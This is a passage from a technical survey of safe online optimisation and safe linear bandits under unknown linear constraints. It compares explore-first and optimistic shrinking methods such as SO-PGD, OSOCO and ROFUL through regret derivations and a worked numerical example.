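whatever the sign of b_i^s. In the example, the learner now plays 1.5 or 2.5, and both are safe. The new rule does require that x^s + γζ_t lies in the known set X, so x^s must not sit on the edge of X, or γ must be smaller. The covariance of the actions is unchanged, and so is the rest of the analysis. Hutchinson and colleagues reach the same place by another route: they shift the coordinates so that the safe starting action is the origin. All its constraint values are then zero, and the mixing rule and the repaired rule coincide. The shift at most doubles the bound on the size of the action set.

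Chaudhary and Kalathil's simulations would not have exposed the gap. Most use a box centred on the origin, where any constraint with a negative value at x^s has more than enough slack. One test uses a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and starts from (0.25, 0.25), where two of the three constraint values are negative. The bound S = √2 is larger than the length of each of the two corresponding rows, which happens to leave enough slack.

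### Three sources of regret

Let x* be the best fixed action in the true safe set, and let x̂ be the point of the pessimistic set nearest to it. The regret splits into three sums:

R_T = Σ_{t ≤ T_0} [f_t(x_t) − f_t(x*)] + Σ_{t > T_0} [f_t(x_t) − f_t(x̂)] + Σ_{t > T_0} [f_t(x̂) − f_t(x*)].

The first sum is the regret from exploration. Any two actions are at most 2L apart and the losses change by at most G per unit of distance, so each exploratory round adds at most 2LG to the regret. The T_0 exploratory rounds therefore add at most 2LG·T_0.

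The second sum is the regret of ordinary gradient descent on a known set. Projection onto a convex set that contains x̂ cannot increase the distance to x̂, so

‖x_{t+1} − x̂‖² ≤ ‖x_t − x̂‖² − 2η∇f_t(x_t)ᵀ(x_t − x̂) + η²G².

By convexity, f_t(x_t) − f_t(x̂) is at most ∇f_t(x_t)ᵀ(x_t − x̂). When we rearrange and sum over the rounds, all the squared distances cancel except the first and last, and the sum is at most 2L²/η + ηG²T/2. Setting η = 2L/(G√T) makes both terms equal to LG√T, so the bound is 2LG√T.

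The third sum is the price of staying inside a set that is too small. To bound it, Chaudhary and Kalathil use a set that the learner cannot compute, namely the true safe set with every limit lowered by the same amount τ. At any action x, the estimated constraint value can exceed the true one by up to β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}, and the pessimistic condition adds a safety margin of the same size. Both are at most βL divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of V. If τ is twice that quantity, the lowered set fits inside the pessimistic set. With the eigenvalue bound from the exploration phase,

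τ ≤ √8·βL/(γσ√T_0).

A geometric lemma from earlier work converts the change in the limits into a distance, showing that x* lies within √d·τ/C(A, b) of the lowered set. The constant C(A, b) depends only on the shape of the true safe set. It is small for sets with narrow corners, because a small change in the limits moves the tip of a narrow corner a long way. The pessimistic set contains the lowered set, so x̂ is also within this distance of x*. Multiplying the distance by G and by the number of rounds gives a bound of order T/√T_0 on the third sum.

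### Balancing the first and third costs

A longer exploration phase raises the first term and lowers the third. If the learner sets T_0 = T^α, the first term is of order T^α and the third is of order T^{1−α/2}. The larger of the two is smallest when α = 1 − α/2, which gives α = 2/3, and both are then of order T^{2/3}. The √T term from gradient descent is smaller than either.

The constants follow from the same calculation. If the two costs are pT_0 and qT/√T_0, setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

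T_0 = (qT/2p)^{2/3}.

At this value of T_0, the margin adds exactly twice as much regret as exploration, and the total is 3pT_0. The learner must know T in advance to choose T_0 this way.

Theorem 1 of Chaudhary and Kalathil uses T_0 = T^{2/3} and requires

T ≥ (√8·β_T·L/(γσΔ^s))³.

The regret then satisfies

R_T ≤ 2LG·T^{2/3} + 2LG·√T + (√(8d)·LG·β_T/(C(A, b)·γσ))·T^{2/3},

and the learner satisfies per-round feasibility with probability at least 1 − δ. The condition on T ensures that τ is no larger than the slack. Without it the lowered set might not contain x^s, or might be empty, and the argument for the third sum would have nothing to work with. Since γ is proportional to the slack, a small slack raises both the minimum horizon and the constant in the bound. The radius β_T adds a factor of about √(log T), so the full rate is T^{2/3}√(log T).

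The theorem states that the regret bound, like the safety guarantee, holds with probability 1 − δ, but the proof supports only 1 − 2δ. Safety requires the confidence ellipsoids to contain the true rows of A. The regret bound also requires the exploratory actions to cover every direction, and each condition can fail with probability δ. Running the algorithm with δ/2 in place of δ restores the 1 − δ guarantee.

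The third term contains an explicit √d, the radius β_T contributes another, and σ is at most 1/√d because the perturbations have length at most 1. With T_0 = T^{2/3}, the third term therefore grows like d^{3/2} if C(A, b) stays the same. Exploring for d·T^{2/3} rounds instead reduces the total to d·T^{2/3}, the order that Hutchinson and colleagues quote for this method.

### The running example over a million rounds

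In the running example, the learner maximises x subject to a·x ≤ 0.5, knows only that a ≤ 2, and starts from the safe action x = 0. The constraint value there is 0 for every a, so the slack is 0.5. Dividing this slack by the bound of 2 gives perturbations of length 0.25. Actions cannot be negative here, so the learner always perturbs upwards, playing 0.25 throughout the exploration phase and losing 0.25 per round.

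After T_0 such plays, the standard error of the estimate of a is 0.1/(0.25·√T_0) = 0.4/√T_0, and a margin of two standard errors is 0.8/√T_0. If the estimate happens to equal the true value of 1, the learner can certify actions up to 0.5/(1 + 0.8/√T_0). That is about 0.4/√T_0 short of the best action, and the learner loses this amount in every later round. The total regret is approximately

0.25·T_0 + 0.4·T/√T_0.

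With T = 10^6, the best T_0 is about 8,600 and the total is about 6,500.

| T_0 | Cost of exploration | Cost of the margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 40,000 | 40,025 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 12,650 | 12,900 |
| 8,600 | 2,150 | 4,310 | 6,460 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 6,500 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 1,260 | 26,260 |

The simple choice T_0 = T^{2/3} = 10,000 is almost as good as the best one. If the horizon were eight times as long, the best T_0 and the total regret would each be four times as large.

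The table leaves out the regret from gradient descent, which is small here. With Theorem 1's step size of 0.002, the learner needs about 120 rounds to climb from 0.25 to the certified limit, which adds about 15 to the regret. An adversary that kept changing the losses could make this part larger, up to the bound of 2,000. Theorem 1's own bound is very loose for this example, at about 100,000 with δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.01.

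The two-standard-error margin is acceptable here because the learner fixes T_0 in advance, takes exploratory actions that do not depend on the noise, and uses the estimate from one round only. The margin is not valid for a learner that keeps updating its set. With normally distributed noise, the estimate is more than two standard errors too low in about 2.3% of runs. Because the learner never corrects its set, in those runs it climbs to a limit slightly above 0.5 and breaks the constraint in nearly all of the remaining 990,000 rounds. SO-PGD with the confidence ellipsoid has the same weakness, although the operator can make such runs as rare as they like through the choice of δ.

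### What the simulations show

For their main experiments, Chaudhary and Kalathil used a two-dimensional box as the true safe set and constraint noise with variance 0.001. They set the horizon to T = 10^6 and T_0 to 10^4, tested two families of losses, and averaged over six runs.

- The linear losses were f_t(x) = c_t(x₁ + x₂) + 1, with c_t drawn at random in each round.
- The quadratic losses were f_t(x) = ½‖x − c_t·x̄‖², where x̄ is a randomly chosen vector of length 2.5.

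All the exploratory actions and the plotted actions from the optimisation phase were safe. The average regret R(t)/t fell towards zero, and R(t)/t^{2/3} settled near 20 for the linear losses and near 4 for the quadratic ones. Regret at the end of the run was therefore about 200,000 and 40,000 respectively, or 0.2 and 0.04 per round.

Chaudhary and Kalathil take the levelling-off of R(t)/t^{2/3} as a sign that the regret is of order T^{2/3}, but this is weak evidence because each curve comes from a single horizon with a single T_0. If the best action lies outside the set when it is frozen, the learner incurs roughly the same regret in every later round, so regret within a run eventually grows in proportion to t. The running example shows that the curve can still look flat. With T_0 = 8,600, the regret grows by 0.0043 per round after exploration, yet R(t)/t^{2/3} moves only from 0.68 to 0.64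 between round 500,000 and round 1,000,000. If the run continued with the same set, the ratio would start to rise again. A proper test would repeat the experiment at several horizons, with a new T_0 for each, and compare the final regrets.

The simulations are better evidence on safety. In a further test, the learner scheduled work for a data centre with servers in five New York electricity zones, using real hourly prices and an unknown safe set, and broke no constraint in 10,000 rounds. In the box experiments, the margin was wider than the noise alone required. With the penalty λ = 0.5 used there, the term √λ·S in the radius is about 0.7 and the noise term about 0.2, so most of the caution, and most of the resulting regret, came from the choice of λ.

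### Several learners on a network

*Dynamic Regret Analysis of Safe Distributed Online Optimization* (Chang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to a network of learners that share one unknown linear constraint. Each learner observes only its own part of the loss and communicates only with its neighbours. All learners explore for T_0 rounds, then pool their measurements through a distributed least-squares procedure that takes on the order of log T rounds. With N learners, the estimation error shrinks like 1/√(N·T_0).

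Each learner ends up with a slightly different pessimistic set. In every later round, each learner takes a gradient step, projects onto its own set, and averages the result with those of its neighbours. The true safe set is convex, so a weighted average of safe points is also safe.

Chang and colleagues compare each learner with a sequence that picks the best safe action separately in every round, a stricter standard known as dynamic regret. Their bound is of order

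T^{2/3}·√(log T) + T^{1/3}·C_T*,

where C_T* is the total distance that the best action travels over the run. If the best action never moves, C_T* is zero and the bound returns to T^{2/3} up to the logarithmic factor. A better-connected network has a smaller constant. They also note that if the constraint were known, there would be nothing to explore and the rate would be √T·(1 + C_T*).

For certain non-convex losses, however, an exploration phase of length T^{2/3} does not worsen the order of the regret, because the known rate for a single learner with a fixed comparison action is already T^{2/3} when the constraint is known. Exploration uses the same mixing rule as SO-PGD, with a slightly different γ. The safety proof has the same gap for negative constraint values, and the same fix, perturbing around x^s, repairs it.

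### An upper bound for one kind of method

The balance between T_0 and T/√T_0 also appears in the simplest bandit problem, where a learner chooses between two options, both safe, with unknown average rewards. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyses a learner that tries each option N times and then commits to the one with the higher average. After N tries the averages are accurate to about √(log T/N), so the regret is at most of order N + T·√(log T/N). This bound is smallest when N is again about T^{2/3}, which makes the regret at most about T^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors.

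Spreading the exploration over the whole run does not help if its amount still follows a fixed schedule. A learner that explores in round t with probability of about t^{−1/3} has a regret bound of the same order. The bound improves when the length of exploration depends on the data. If the learner alternates between the two options until their confidence intervals separate, and then drops the worse one, its regret is of order √(T log T). This takes few rounds when the options differ a lot and more when they are nearly equal, but then each round spent on the worse option adds little regret.

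The earlier T^{2/3} bound of Amani and colleagues for Safe-LUCB has the same three parts. For SO-PGD, T^{2/3} is an upper bound on the regret of one kind of method. Proving that any safe learner must incur this much regret would require a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. Chaudhary and Kalathil left open whether a better rate was possible without stronger assumptions, and Hutchinson and colleagues later showed that it was by proving a √T bound. In the running example, the set is frozen after 8,600 rounds of exploration, so the learner leaves most of the information unused. It receives more than 990,000 further readings at actions close to 0.5, and each carries about four times as much information about a as a reading at 0.25.

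## Learning the constraint while optimising: how √T regret is reached

A learner does not need a separate exploration phase if the actions it takes anyway reveal the part of the boundary that matters. Playing the best action certified as safe does not guarantee this. Suppose that actions are pairs (x₁, x₂) with |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 0.5, the reward is x₁, and the constraint is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ ≤ 0.5. The learner knows that a₁ = 1 and that a₂ lies between −1 and 1. It can certify the actions with x₁ + |x₂| ≤ 0.5, and the best of these is (0.5, 0). A constraint reading there doesn't depend on a₂, so the learner keeps playing (0.5, 0). If a₂ = −1, the action (1, 0.5) is safe and has reward 1, so the learner loses 0.5 in every round.

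The remedy is to take the action's direction from the optimistic set and its length from the pessimistic set. An action is possibly safe if x₁ ≤ 0.5 + |x₂|, so (1, 0.5) is one of the best actions in the optimistic set. In the worst case its constraint value is 1.5, three times the limit, so the learner scales it down to a third and plays (1/3, 1/6), which is certified safe. A reading at this point does depend on a₂, so the learner can rule out the larger values of a₂. As it does, it shrinks the action less, and its plays end up close to (1, 0.5).

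The learner shrinks the action towards the safe starting action, here the origin. If it instead moved to the nearest certified point, as SO-PGD's projection does, it would go from (1, 0.5) back to (0.5, 0) and learn nothing about a₂.

### OSOCO step by step

Hutchinson and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for online convex optimization, Optimistically Safe OCO (OSOCO), which they published at the AISTATS conference in 2025. They make the same assumptions as for SO-PGD but shift the coordinates so that the safe starting action is the origin. The slack of each constraint is then its limit b_i, and b_min is the smallest of these limits.

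OSOCO divides the run into phases. At the start of a phase, the learner does the following.

1. It computes the regularised least-squares estimate of each row of A from all the data so far.
2. It builds the pessimistic and the optimistic set from the confidence ellipsoids. Both stay fixed until the phase ends.
3. It starts a fresh copy of an ordinary online optimisation algorithm, which gets the optimistic set as its action set and has no other information about safety.

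Each round within the phase then goes like this.

1. The optimisation algorithm proposes an action x̃_t from the optimistic set.
2. The learner finds the largest number γ_t between 0 and 1 for which γ_t·x̃_t lies in the pessimistic set.
3. It plays x_t = γ_t·x̃_t, sees the loss function f_t and gets a noisy reading of Ax_t.
4. It passes f_t to the optimisation algorithm and adds x_t x_tᵀ to the data matrix V.

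The phase ends when the determinant of V has more than doubled since the phase began. The determinant measures how much the learner has explored in all directions together, so the learner rebuilds its sets only when it has gained substantial information. The determinant can double only about d·log T times, so there are few restarts.

The learner plays x̃_t itself only when γ_t = 1. The optimisation algorithm can still learn from other rounds, because in this setting the learner sees the entire loss function and can evaluate it at x̃_t.

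### What shrinking costs

The regret splits into the cost of shrinking and the regret that the learner would have had if it had played the optimistic actions:

R_T = Σ [f_t(x_t) − f_t(x̃_t)] + Σ [f_t(x̃_t) − f_t(x*)].

To bound the first sum, take a single constraint aᵀx ≤ b and write w(x) = β‖x‖_{V⁻¹} for the confidence width at x. The width scales with the action, so w(γx) = γw(x). If γ_t = 1, shrinking costs nothing. If γ_t is less than 1, the played action lies exactly on the edge of the pessimistic set:

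âᵀx_t + w(x_t) = b.

The proposed action lies in the optimistic set, so âᵀx̃_t − w(x̃_t) ≤ b. Multiplying by γ_t gives

âᵀx_t − w(x_t) ≤ γ_t·b.

Subtracting this from the equation above leaves 2w(x_t) ≥ (1 − γ_t)b, or

1 − γ_t ≤ 2w(x_t)/b.

With several constraints, the same argument applies to whichever one stops the action, and b_min replaces b.

In the running example this holds with equality. After 100 plays at 0.25 with a margin of two standard errors, the possibly safe limit was 0.54 and the certified limit was 0.46. The learner has to shrink its action by about 15%, which matches the value of 2w(x_t)/b, about 0.15.

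The right-hand side contains the width at the action the learner played, and the reading from that round reduces this width. A bound in terms of w(x̃_t) would be much less useful, because the learner gets no reading at x̃_t. The two widths can be related only because x_t and x̃_t point in the same direction.

Let D be twice the largest length of any action, and let G bound the gradients of the losses. Shrinking then increases the loss in round t by at most G(1 − γ_t)‖x̃_t‖, which is at most (DG/b)·w(x_t). The remaining step is to sum the widths over all rounds.

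When the learner plays x_t, the determinant of V grows by the factor 1 + ‖x_t‖²_{V⁻¹}. Multiplying these factors over the whole run gives the final determinant divided by the initial one, and with the determinant bound used earlier for the confidence radius,

Π (1 + ‖x_t‖²_{V⁻¹}) ≤ (1 + TL²/(λd))^d,

where L = D/2. If λ is at least L², each term ‖x_t‖²_{V⁻¹} is at most 1. For numbers u between 0 and 1, u ≤ 2 log(1 + u), so taking logarithms gives

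Σ ‖x_t‖²_{V⁻¹} ≤ 2d·log(1 + TL²/(λd)).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the unsquared terms is at most √T times the square root of this bound, or about √(dT log T). This result is the elliptic potential lemma, a standard tool for analysing linear bandits. A round with a large width adds a lot to the sum, but it also raises the determinant substantially, which can happen only a limited number of times. Multiplying the sum by the confidence radius, which is of order √d, gives a total regret from shrinking of order d√T/b_min, up to logarithmic factors.

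The calculation used an up-to-date V, while OSOCO keeps V fixed during a phase. Since the determinant at most doubles before the learner rebuilds its sets, the fixed widths exceed the current ones by a factor of at most √2. (The published proof uses the cruder factor 2.)

For the second sum, the optimistic set contains the true safe set whenever the confidence ellipsoids contain the true constraint parameters, so x* is among the points against which the optimisation algorithm's regret is measured. If that regret is at most C√τ over a phase of τ rounds, the total over N phases is at most C√(NT). With N of order d log T, this is again of order √T.

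Hutchinson and colleagues put these pieces together in their Theorem 1. With λ = max(1, D²), T ≥ 3 and a confidence radius that covers all constraints at once, OSOCO satisfies every constraint in every round and has regret

R_T ≤ (4DG/b_min)·β_T·√(3dT log T) + C√(4dT log T) + 2DG√(2T log(1/δ)),

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The last term covers the optimisation algorithm's own random choices. Safety depends only on the confidence ellipsoids, so that part of the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ.

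OSOCO's margin keeps shrinking in the directions where the learner plays, while SO-PGD's stays fixed. Under OSOCO, the learner also spends no rounds exploring directions that the optimistic actions avoid.

### Searching a set that is not convex

The optimistic set is hard to search because it may not be convex. In the two-dimensional example, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) are both possibly safe, the first if a₂ is −1 and the second if a₂ is 1. Their midpoint (1, 0) has constraint value 1 for every value of a₂, so it is certainly unsafe.

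A non-convex set rules out plain gradient descent, because projecting onto it can move the learner away from the comparison action. The optimisation algorithm also has to randomise, because an adversary can force any deterministic learner on such a set into regret proportional to T.

One choice is Hedge, an algorithm that keeps a weight for each action in a finite list, lowers the weights of actions with high losses, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. A version of Hedge for continuous sets has C of order √d, up to logarithmic factors, which brings OSOCO's regret to order d√T. But the learner must then update a grid over the action set, and the number of points grows exponentially with d.

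Hutchinson and colleagues therefore offer a version that needs less computation. The width depends on the Euclidean length of the vector V^{−1/2}x. They replace this length with √d times the vector's largest coordinate in absolute value, which is never smaller. The new optimistic set therefore contains the old one, so it still contains x*. The largest absolute coordinate is the maximum of 2d linear functions, one for each coordinate and sign, so the new set is a union of 2d convex sets.

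In the two-dimensional example, the optimistic set already has this form. It is the union of the set where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5 and the set where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5.

The learner runs gradient descent separately in each of the 2d sets and uses Hedge to choose which of the resulting actions to propose. This takes 2d projections per round and runs in polynomial time. The wider set increases the regret by a further factor of √d, to order d^{3/2}√T. In simulations, OSOCO did not violate any fixed constraint and had lower regret than SO-PGD. The method also extends to constraints that vary randomly from round to round.

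### A general version with two oracles

Sridharan and Yoo (ICML 2025) reached the √T rate by a more general route. They allow any class F of constraint functions, and the constraint may depend on a context that the learner sees before acting. Their algorithm uses two subroutines, which they call oracles.

- The regression oracle predicts the constraint value at each action. It guarantees that the squared errors of its predictions, summed over the run, are at most some number Q, with probability at least 1 − δ.
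- The online-learning oracle receives a new action set in every round and picks an action from it, possibly at random. It guarantees low regret against the best action that belongs to all of the sets.

In each round, the learner keeps the functions in F whose total squared distance from the oracle's past predictions is at most Q. It uses these functions to form the optimistic and pessimistic sets. The online-learning oracle outputs a distribution over the optimistic set, and a mapping turns this into a distribution over the pessimistic set. The learner draws its action from this second distribution.

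How well this works depends on the mapping. Moving into the pessimistic set raises the expected loss, but the learner may gain information. Let Δ(x) be the difference between the largest and smallest constraint values at x among the functions the learner still considers possible. Sridharan and Yoo define κ* as the largest possible ratio of the expected extra loss to the expected value of Δ at the played action. If κ* is small, the expected extra loss can be large only in rounds where the learner is still very uncertain about the constraint at the action it plays.

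Their Theorem 4.3 bounds the regret, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, by

κ*·min over α of {αT + 20·Q·E(α)/α} + (regret of the online-learning oracle) + √(T log(1/δ)).

Here E(α) is the eluder dimension of F, the length of the longest sequence of actions in which no action's value can be reliably predicted from the values of the earlier ones. For each action in the sequence, two functions in F nearly agree on all the earlier actions but differ by more than some threshold, at least α, on the new one. The expression in braces bounds the sum of Δ over the run. Rounds in which Δ is at most α contribute at most αT in total, and the eluder dimension limits how many rounds can have a larger Δ.

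For a linear constraint, the mapping is the same shrinking step as in OSOCO. By their Lemma 5.2, κ* is then at most the steepness of the losses times the largest action length, divided by b. The earlier inequality explains why, and its derivation doesn't require an ellipsoid. The largest possible constraint value at x_t is b and the smallest is at most γ_t·b, so 1 − γ_t ≤ Δ(x_t)/b, where Δ is 2w for ellipsoids.

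For linear functions, Q is of order d log T and the eluder dimension is of order d log(1/α). Choosing α of order d/√T makes both terms in braces of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. For linear losses, the total regret is then of order

(d/b)·√T·log(T/(dδ)).

The learner must know from the start that every action of length at most b is safe, which is the same as knowing that the constraint vector has length at most 1. The shrinking step also works if the constraint passes through a known increasing curve, in which case κ* grows with the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its shallowest.

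Linear losses also make the non-convex optimistic set easier to handle. The online-learning oracle can run gradient descent on the set's convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of optimistic actions. Drawing one of the averaged actions with probability equal to its weight gives the same expected loss as playing the average.

For general losses, Sridharan and Yoo prove that a suitable oracle exists but do not construct one. OSOCO gives a more concrete result for convex losses, but Sridharan and Yoo's theorem covers many more kinds of constraint if a good mapping can be found. For an arbitrary class, they write the best mapping as the solution of a min-max problem that may be hard to solve. They also prove that if no mapping keeps the trade-off between loss and information under control, no safe learner's regret can grow more slowly than T.

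### Larger reward bonuses in linear bandits

Algorithms for safe linear bandits had reached the √T rate several years earlier. In 2019, *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* gave a bound of order d^{3/2}√T for a learner that draws a random reward vector in each round and plays the certified action that is best for that vector. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) lowered the dependence on the dimension to d by using optimism differently.

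An ordinary optimistic bandit algorithm plays the action x with the largest value of θ̂ᵀx + w(x), the estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus ensures that this value is at least the true reward of the best action, so the regret in any round is at most twice the width w(x) at the chosen action. With an unknown constraint this argument can fail, because the learner may only play actions in the pessimistic set, and the best action may lie outside it.

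Pacchiano and colleagues keep the learner inside the pessimistic set and enlarge the reward bonus to make up for the actions that set excludes. They multiply the reward width by α_r and the cost width by α_c, where both factors are at least 1. The constraint is the looser one described earlier, on the average cost of a distribution over actions, and the slack is again τ − c₀.

The required size of the bonus follows from a mixing argument. Suppose that the best distribution is not yet certified, and let w be the width at its average action. Its pessimistic cost is at most τ + (1 + α_c)w. If the learner mixes it with the safe starting action, giving weight η to the best distribution, the mixture becomes certified at some

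η ≥ (τ − c₀)/(τ − c₀ + (1 + α_c)w).

Let ρ be the difference in mean reward between the best distribution and the safe starting action. Mixing loses (1 − η)ρ of reward, while the enlarged bonus adds at least η(α_r − 1)w. The bonus outweighs the loss whenever

(1 + α_c)ρ ≤ (τ − c₀)(α_r − 1).

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ρ is at most 1, and the 2020 paper uses the condition 1 + α_c ≤ (τ − c₀)(α_r − 1). Setting α_c = 1 gives α_r = 1 + 2/(τ − c₀) and regret of order d√T/(τ − c₀), up to logarithmic factors.

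The later paper by Pacchiano and colleagues, on stage-wise constraints, improves on this by using the known reward r₀ of the safe starting action. Since ρ is at most 1 − r₀, a smaller bonus multiplier, α_r = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀), is enough. With a slack τ − c₀ of 0.1 and r₀ = 0.8, the multiplier falls from 21 to 5.

That paper also replaces the limit on a distribution's expected cost with a limit on the mean cost of every action played, which must hold with high probability. The learner can no longer choose randomly between actions, since it might select an unsafe one. Instead, it has to play a point on the line between the safe starting action and the best action, and that point must be an available action. The paper therefore assumes that the action set is star-convex around the safe starting action, meaning that it contains the line segment from that action to each of its other points.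 Every convex set that contains the safe starting action meets this condition.

The stricter problem can be unsolvable without intermediate actions. In a bandit with unrelated options, the learner gains no information about the other options' costs by playing the safe one, so it can never confirm that a second option is safe. The looser constraint avoids this because the learner can choose an untested option with a small probability.

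The proof needs almost no change under star-convexity. The resulting algorithm, LC-LUCB, has the d√T bound given earlier. Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a worst-case lower bound of order d√T for this class of bandit problems, so no method can improve the dependence on d and T in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

In simulations with ten-dimensional actions and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, LC-LUCB had lower regret than the Thompson sampling method at each limit while satisfying the constraint. The results were averages over ten runs of one synthetic problem, but a second experiment with randomly drawn problems gave a similar result.

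### ROFUL: shrinking instead of a fixed bonus

A fixed bonus has to be large enough for the worst case, and the learner uses it even when the problem turns out to be easy. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* replaces the bonus with the shrinking step in an algorithm called ROFUL (restrained optimism in the face of uncertainty). The paper later inspired OSOCO.

In each round, ROFUL finds the action x̃_t in the optimistic set with the largest optimistic reward, shrinks that action until it is certified, and plays the result. It can update its sets after every round because the reward vector stays fixed and there is no separate optimisation algorithm to restart.

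Suppose that actions have length at most 1 and that the learner knows a bound S_a, no smaller than b, on the length of the constraint vector. Any action of length at most b/S_a is then safe, so the learner never needs to shrink an action by more than the factor b/S_a. Since x̃_t is optimistic about both the reward and the constraint, the best safe reward is at most θᵀx̃_t + 2w(x̃_t). The regret in round t is therefore at most

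(1 − γ_t)θᵀx̃_t + 2w(x̃_t).

By the shrinking inequality, the first term is at most 2‖θ‖w(x_t)/b. The second term equals 2w(x_t)/γ_t, which is at most 2S_a·w(x_t)/b. Adding up the widths gives ROFUL's general bound, which holds together with safety at every round with probability at least 1 − δ:

R_T ≤ (2(‖θ‖ + S_a)/b)·β_T·√(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))).

This bound has the same order, d√T/b, as the bound for a fixed bonus, but the constants differ. If S_θ is the learner's bound on the length of θ, a fixed-bonus method adapted to the same setting has S_θ + b where ROFUL has ‖θ‖ + S_a. ROFUL's bound is therefore smaller when the learner has greatly overestimated the possible rewards but has a fairly tight bound on the constraint vector.

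Simulations with ten random directions and 30 trials fit this comparison. When b was drawn between 0.25 and 1, ROFUL had lower average regret than the fixed-bonus method. When b was between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar, but ROFUL's results varied more across trials.

The dimension d matters less if one direction is clearly best. Let Δ_r be the difference between the best safe reward and the highest reward of any safe action in another direction. If Δ_r is positive, ROFUL picks a wrong direction in about d²log²T/(b²Δ_r²) rounds. A learner that knows Δ_r can run ROFUL until it has identified the best direction and then solve a one-dimensional problem along it. Its regret is of order d²/(b²Δ_r) + √T/b, up to logarithmic factors, so for large T the leading term does not depend on d. But Δ_r is zero for any convex safe set with more than one direction, because directions very close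 to the best one are almost as good, so the result is useful mainly when the learner chooses among a finite number of directions.

A finite number of directions also makes the computation easier. In general, ROFUL has to maximise a convex function over a set that may not be convex, which can be intractable. Along each line from the origin, a convex function reaches its maximum at one of the two ends, so the learner only has to check those points.

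For such sets, *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* also gives an elimination method, Safe-PE, which discards directions with low estimated rewards. Its regret bound has order √(dT)/b² when the number of directions is moderate. In a simulation with ten coordinate directions, Safe-PE had clearly higher regret than ROFUL, despite its bound's better dependence on d.

### The running example, certified anew after every round

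In the running example there is only one direction, so the learner simply plays the largest certified action and updates the limit after every round. It starts at 0.25, as before, but its actions soon approach 0.5. After t rounds near 0.5, the standard error of the estimate of a is about 0.1/√(0.25t) = 0.2/√t. A margin of two standard errors is 0.4/√t, which puts the certified limit about 0.2/√t below the best action. Summed over the run, the leading term of the regret is

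Σ 0.2/√t ≈ 0.4·√T,

or 400 for a million rounds, compared with about 6,500 for the explore-first learner.

| Round | Certified limit, updated every round | Regret so far, updated every round | Regret so far, explore-first with T_0 = 8,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 4 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.498 | 40 | 2,160 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4998 | 400 | 6,460 |

The learner that keeps updating is ahead from the start because it leaves 0.25 after the first round. Its advantage also grows with the horizon, since a run eight times as long multiplies its regret by about 2.8 and the explore-first learner's by 4.

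But the comparison is slightly unfair, because a margin of two standard errors is not valid for a learner that keeps updating. With the valid margin from before (δ = 0.05, λ = 0.01 and S = 2), the learner's regret is about 1,300, still a fifth of 6,500. Updating in phases, as OSOCO does, would raise this regret by roughly a fifth and take at most 25 updates in the whole run.

The bound in OSOCO's theorem is much higher than this figure. Its first term alone is about 450,000 here, close to the 500,000 that the learner would lose by playing 0 in every round. Much of the excess comes from the choice λ = max(1, D²), which is 4 in this example and adds a term of 4 to the confidence radius, about ten times the noise term. The direct calculation therefore shows the advantage over exploring first at a million rounds, while the theorem establishes only how the regret grows with T.

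## How much slack the safe starting action needs

A learner can have a safe starting action and still be unable to learn anything. In an example from Sridharan and Yoo, the losses are linear and the constraint is fᵀx ≤ 0, for an unknown vector f of length at most 1. The origin satisfies this constraint for every f, but any other action x violates it when f points in the same direction as x. The origin is therefore the only action the learner knows is safe at the start, and it has zero slack because its constraint value is exactly at the limit.

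Playing the origin reveals nothing about f. The reading is fᵀ0 + w_t = w_t, which is pure noise, so the pessimistic set still contains only the origin after any number of rounds. Suppose the actions are the points of the unit disc and the loss is −x₁. If f = (−1, 0), the best safe action is (1, 0), and the learner incurs a regret of 1 in every round it stays at the origin. If f = (1, 0), playing (1, 0) breaks the constraint, and the learner cannot distinguish this case from the first using readings at the origin.

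Risking an unsafe step doesn't help either. Until the learner leaves the origin, its readings don't depend on f, so neither does the probability p that it ever leaves. Its first step away is unsafe under either f or −f, unless the step is at right angles to f. For some f, the learner therefore breaks the constraint with probability at least p/2, so per-round feasibility requires p to be at most 2δ.

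Linear functions have a small eluder dimension, and both of the oracles in Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm exist here, so the difficulty does not come from the class of constraints. They also prove a more general version. Suppose a learner starts with a set of safe actions and cannot certify any action outside it as safe, even from the exact constraint values at every action inside. If the best safe action is better than everything in the set by at least c, every safe learner has regret of at least cT.

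### What slack buys

Write Δ for the slack of the starting action x^s, and let S again bound the length of each constraint vector. A step u away from x^s changes each constraint value by at most S‖u‖, so every action within a distance of

r = Δ/S

is safe. Slack is measured in units of the constraint, and the learner needs the bound S to convert it into a distance.

Within this ball the learner can measure how steeply the constraint rises in any direction. If it plays n times at distance r from x^s, the slope changes the reading by r times its own size, while the noise has standard deviation R. The standard error of the estimated slope is therefore R/(r√n). For a standard error of ε, the learner needs

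n = R²/(r²ε²) = R²S²/(Δ²ε²)

rounds. Halving the slack doubles the error after a fixed number of rounds and quadruples the number of rounds needed for a fixed accuracy. If the learner has to cover all d directions with random perturbations, it needs about d times as many rounds.

### How the published bounds depend on slack

These scaling laws apply directly to SO-PGD, the explore-first method, because it stays in the first ball throughout its exploration phase. Chaudhary and Kalathil use perturbations of size γ = Δ/S and require the later safety margin to be no larger than the slack. Together, these requirements give

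T_0 ≥ 8β²L²/(γ²σ²Δ²),

which grows as Δ^{−4}, since γ is proportional to Δ. The algorithm explores for T_0 = T^{2/3} rounds, so T has to grow as the 3/2 power of this, or as Δ^{−6}. Halving the slack multiplies the shortest horizon that the theorem covers by 64.

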